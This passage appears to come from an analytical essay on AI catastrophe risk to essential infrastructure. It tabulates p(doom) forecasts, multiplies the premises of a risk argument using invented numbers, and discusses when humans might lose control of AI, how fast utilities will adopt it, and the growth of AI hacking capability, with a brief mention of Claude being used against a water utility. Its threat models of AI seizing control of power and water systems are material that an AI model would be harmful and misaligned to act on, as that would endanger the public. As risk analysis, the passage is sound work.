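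| Who gave the estimate, and when | What had to happen | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | About 2% |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | The same | 12% |
| Tournament superforecasters and AI experts, 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people, by 2100 | About 0.4% and 3% |
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, no deadline | Median 5% |
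| Specialists surveyed by Saeri and colleagues, 2025 | Over a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar, from misaligned AI within five years | About 17%, or 9% with precautions |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
| The same experts, 2026 | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage from AI, by 2050 | 62% |
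| Hinton, 2024 | Extinction within three decades | 10–20% |
| Hubinger, 2026 | Extinction within a decade | Over 10% |

The philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of one in six is for existential catastrophe, which includes a permanent collapse of civilization that some people survive, but *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) quotes it as a probability of human extinction by 2100. The same paper reports that, as of March 2026, users of the prediction site Metaculus put the probability of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5 percent, with AI accounting for about 3 percentage points of that.

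### Multiplying the five premises

To estimate the risk from infrastructure specifically, someone would have to assign a probability to each premise of the argument. Joe Carlsmith did this for a different argument, about power-seeking AI. He multiplied his probabilities and got more than 10 percent, while reviewers who used the same premises got different results.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that for the period up to 2050, premise 1 has a probability of 90 percent, premises 2, 3 and 4 have 20 percent each, and premise 5 has 1 percent. If the premises are independent, the chance of mass death is

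0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0072,

or about 0.7 percent. Multiplying this by 0.01 for premise 5 gives a chance of extinction of about 1 in 14,000.

The premises probably aren't independent, because a very capable AI would make several of them more likely at once. Suppose there is a one in five chance of superintelligence by 2050. If it arrives, premises 2, 3 and 4 have a probability of 80 percent each and premise 5 has 5 percent. If it doesn't, premises 2, 3 and 4 have 5 percent each and premise 5 has zero. Averaged over both cases, every premise is exactly as likely as before. But the chance of mass death is now

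0.9 × (0.2 × 0.8³ + 0.8 × 0.05³) = 0.092.

| | Independent premises | Correlated premises |
|---|---|---|
| Mass death | 0.7% | 9.2% |
| Extinction | 0.007% | 0.5% |

Someone who multiplies the average probabilities could therefore underestimate the risk of mass death by a factor of 13, and of extinction by a factor of 64, even if they judged every premise correctly. They can avoid this by estimating each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. In this example, the probability of premise 3 rises from 20 percent to 65 percent if they assume that an AI controls the region's services.

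Correlation could also lower the risk. If utilities had equally good AI to defend and restart their plants by the time AI could break into a thousand of them, premise 4 would be less likely when premise 2 was true.

The probability of mass death is higher if an AI could cause it by more than one route. Suppose an AI could break into infrastructure, be given control of it, or act on a government's orders, and each route has the same probability as the one above. If the premises are independent, the three routes together have about a 2 percent chance. If the premises are correlated, the total rises from 9 percent for one route to about 16 percent for all three. It doesn't triple, because all three routes depend almost entirely on superintelligence arriving, which has only a one in five chance.

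This is also why a high estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI is weak evidence about the danger from AI control of power and water systems. Most or all of the estimated risk may come from other routes. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that nearly all the AI leaders its reporters ask in private say they most fear an engineered pathogen.

### Four dates

Forecasts of when this could happen often conflate four dates: when AI outperforms people at most work, when people permanently lose control of it, when it runs essential services, and when industry can keep going without people. These may not happen in that order.

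Forecasters have studied the first date most. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts from April and May 2026 for artificial general intelligence, or AGI. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a professional in the top tenth of their field at nearly all the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical job, for at most five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25 percent chance that it comes before 2039 and a 25 percent chance that it comes after 2065. Connor Leahy says that most experts he speaks with think superintelligence, a much higher standard, is possible within five years.

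The second date could come before the first. David Dalrymple, who until 2026 directed a British government program on safeguards for AI, wrote in a post quoted in *The three main doctrines* that an "irrecoverable loss-of-control event" seemed to be 1 to 5 years away, and extinction 10 to 20 years away. He thought people might lose control through economic competition or AI's psychological hold over them. Neither requires an AI to break into a power station or to be better than people at everything.

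Dalrymple has since become much more optimistic. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 podcast, he put his probability of doom below 5 percent, compared with more than 70 percent in 2022. One reason is that he thinks recent models have begun to show something like wisdom, although he admits he can't pass on his evidence for this to others. He still considers the gradual disempowerment of biological humans inevitable, but he doesn't think it is necessarily bad, so he doesn't automatically count it as doom, as many other people would. One danger he still takes seriously is competition for land between solar farms and food, as in Critch and Tsimerman's story about a machine economy.

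Leahy's warning that humanity may have only 18 months left is also about loss of control. He gave it in Everlast AI's German-language interview *KI-Forscher schlägt ALARM* ("AI researcher sounds the alarm"). The interview must date from summer 2026, because Leahy discusses the US government's withdrawal of Fable in June 2026, although an interview archive dates it to October 2025. The 18 months would then end around the start of 2028.

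The video is titled "We have 18 months left!", which is stronger than what Leahy said. He expects AI that improves itself to do so very quickly. If it does, he thinks this would probably be the point of no return, and he called it "quite possible" within 18 months. If self-improvement turns out to be slow, he said, "it's not over yet". Asked about the effect of pausing today, he put the chance that it was already too late at 30 to 40 percent, then 10 to 20, then about 10, all in one answer. His numbers are a guide to how worried he is, but they aren't a sound basis for a forecast.

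Like Dalrymple, Leahy expects humans to lose control long before the last of them die. He says the period in between, from the second date to the fourth, might last one to 20 years, during which humans might be "maintaining infrastructure until the robots are ready". They would be disempowered, but an AI that still needed them to repair its power supply would have a strong reason to keep many of them alive.

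The panel's AGI forecast uses a definition that leaves out physical work, so it doesn't settle the fourth date. A system could meet that definition in 2050 and still have no robot able to replace a corroded valve.

### Whether adoption takes decades

The third date, when AI runs essential services, will come at a different time for each utility. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known argument that it is far off. They distinguish between inventing an AI method, building products with it, and getting people to adopt those products and reorganize their work around them. Factories, for example, gained little from electric motors for decades because owners first had to redesign the factory floor.

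Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes can kill. Users in those fields want evidence that a system is safe, regulators demand it, and early products often disappoint. They cite a widely used hospital tool for predicting sepsis that missed two thirds of cases when outside researchers tested it. They also think people can keep control of AI with familiar methods such as audits, monitoring and fail-safes, because an AI has only as much power as people let it have.

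Narayanan and Kapoor could accept that AI research is speeding up and still expect utilities to take decades to adopt AI, because failures at a utility can do more harm. A failed chlorine pump can make a town ill, whereas a failed experiment at an AI company wastes some computing time.

A better objection is that a utility doesn't always have to rebuild anything to hand control to AI. A factory owner in 1900 had to rearrange the machines to make good use of electric motors, but a modern waterworks may already have pumps that take commands from a computer. Its supplier could add an AI model with a software update. The utility would still need to test the model, but that might take only months, especially if a staff shortage gave it a reason to hurry and the rules didn't cover the model.

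The argument also applies only when operators hand control to AI. An attacker used Claude against the water utility in Monterrey, which had not adopted Claude itself. Slow adoption doesn't slow down an intruder, but it does give people some protection, because utilities that haven't automated still employ people who can run the equipment by hand.

### What faster software speeds up

Experts may also be underestimating how fast AI is improving. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about the longest software tasks that an AI could complete with 80 percent reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, 2026, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos reached 3.1 hours. This result is a reason to give more weight to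 the panel's forecasts for rapid progress, though one fast result doesn't prove that the panel's 2050 date for AGI is too late.

As METR (2025), a group that tests AI models, notes, some researchers think that automating AI research would transform the economy, and others doubt it. Much depends on how much of a job is software. If a project would normally take *T* years, software and design take up a share *f* of that time, and AI does that share *s* times as fast, the project takes

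T × (1 − f + f ÷ s)

years. Suppose that replacing a region's old pumps, controllers and transformers would take ten years, three of them for design and software. If AI did those three years' work ten times as fast, the whole project would still take 7.3 years. No speedup of the software could bring it below seven.

Better AI could greatly speed up finding flaws in programs, adapting attack code to another controller and writing control software, because these are nearly all software work. The same is true of fixing flaws and detecting intruders. Training a repair crew or running a safety trial through a whole winter is much harder to speed up. Robots fall in between, because AI might quickly learn to control them better, but somebody still has to build the factories, mines and power lines that a robot industry would need. The fourth date could therefore be far off even if the first came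 early.

People defending infrastructure also have to wait for physical equipment. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in February that the length of hacking tasks AI can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. If that continues, the tasks will be about 34 times as long after two years, which is how long a utility may have to wait for a large transformer.
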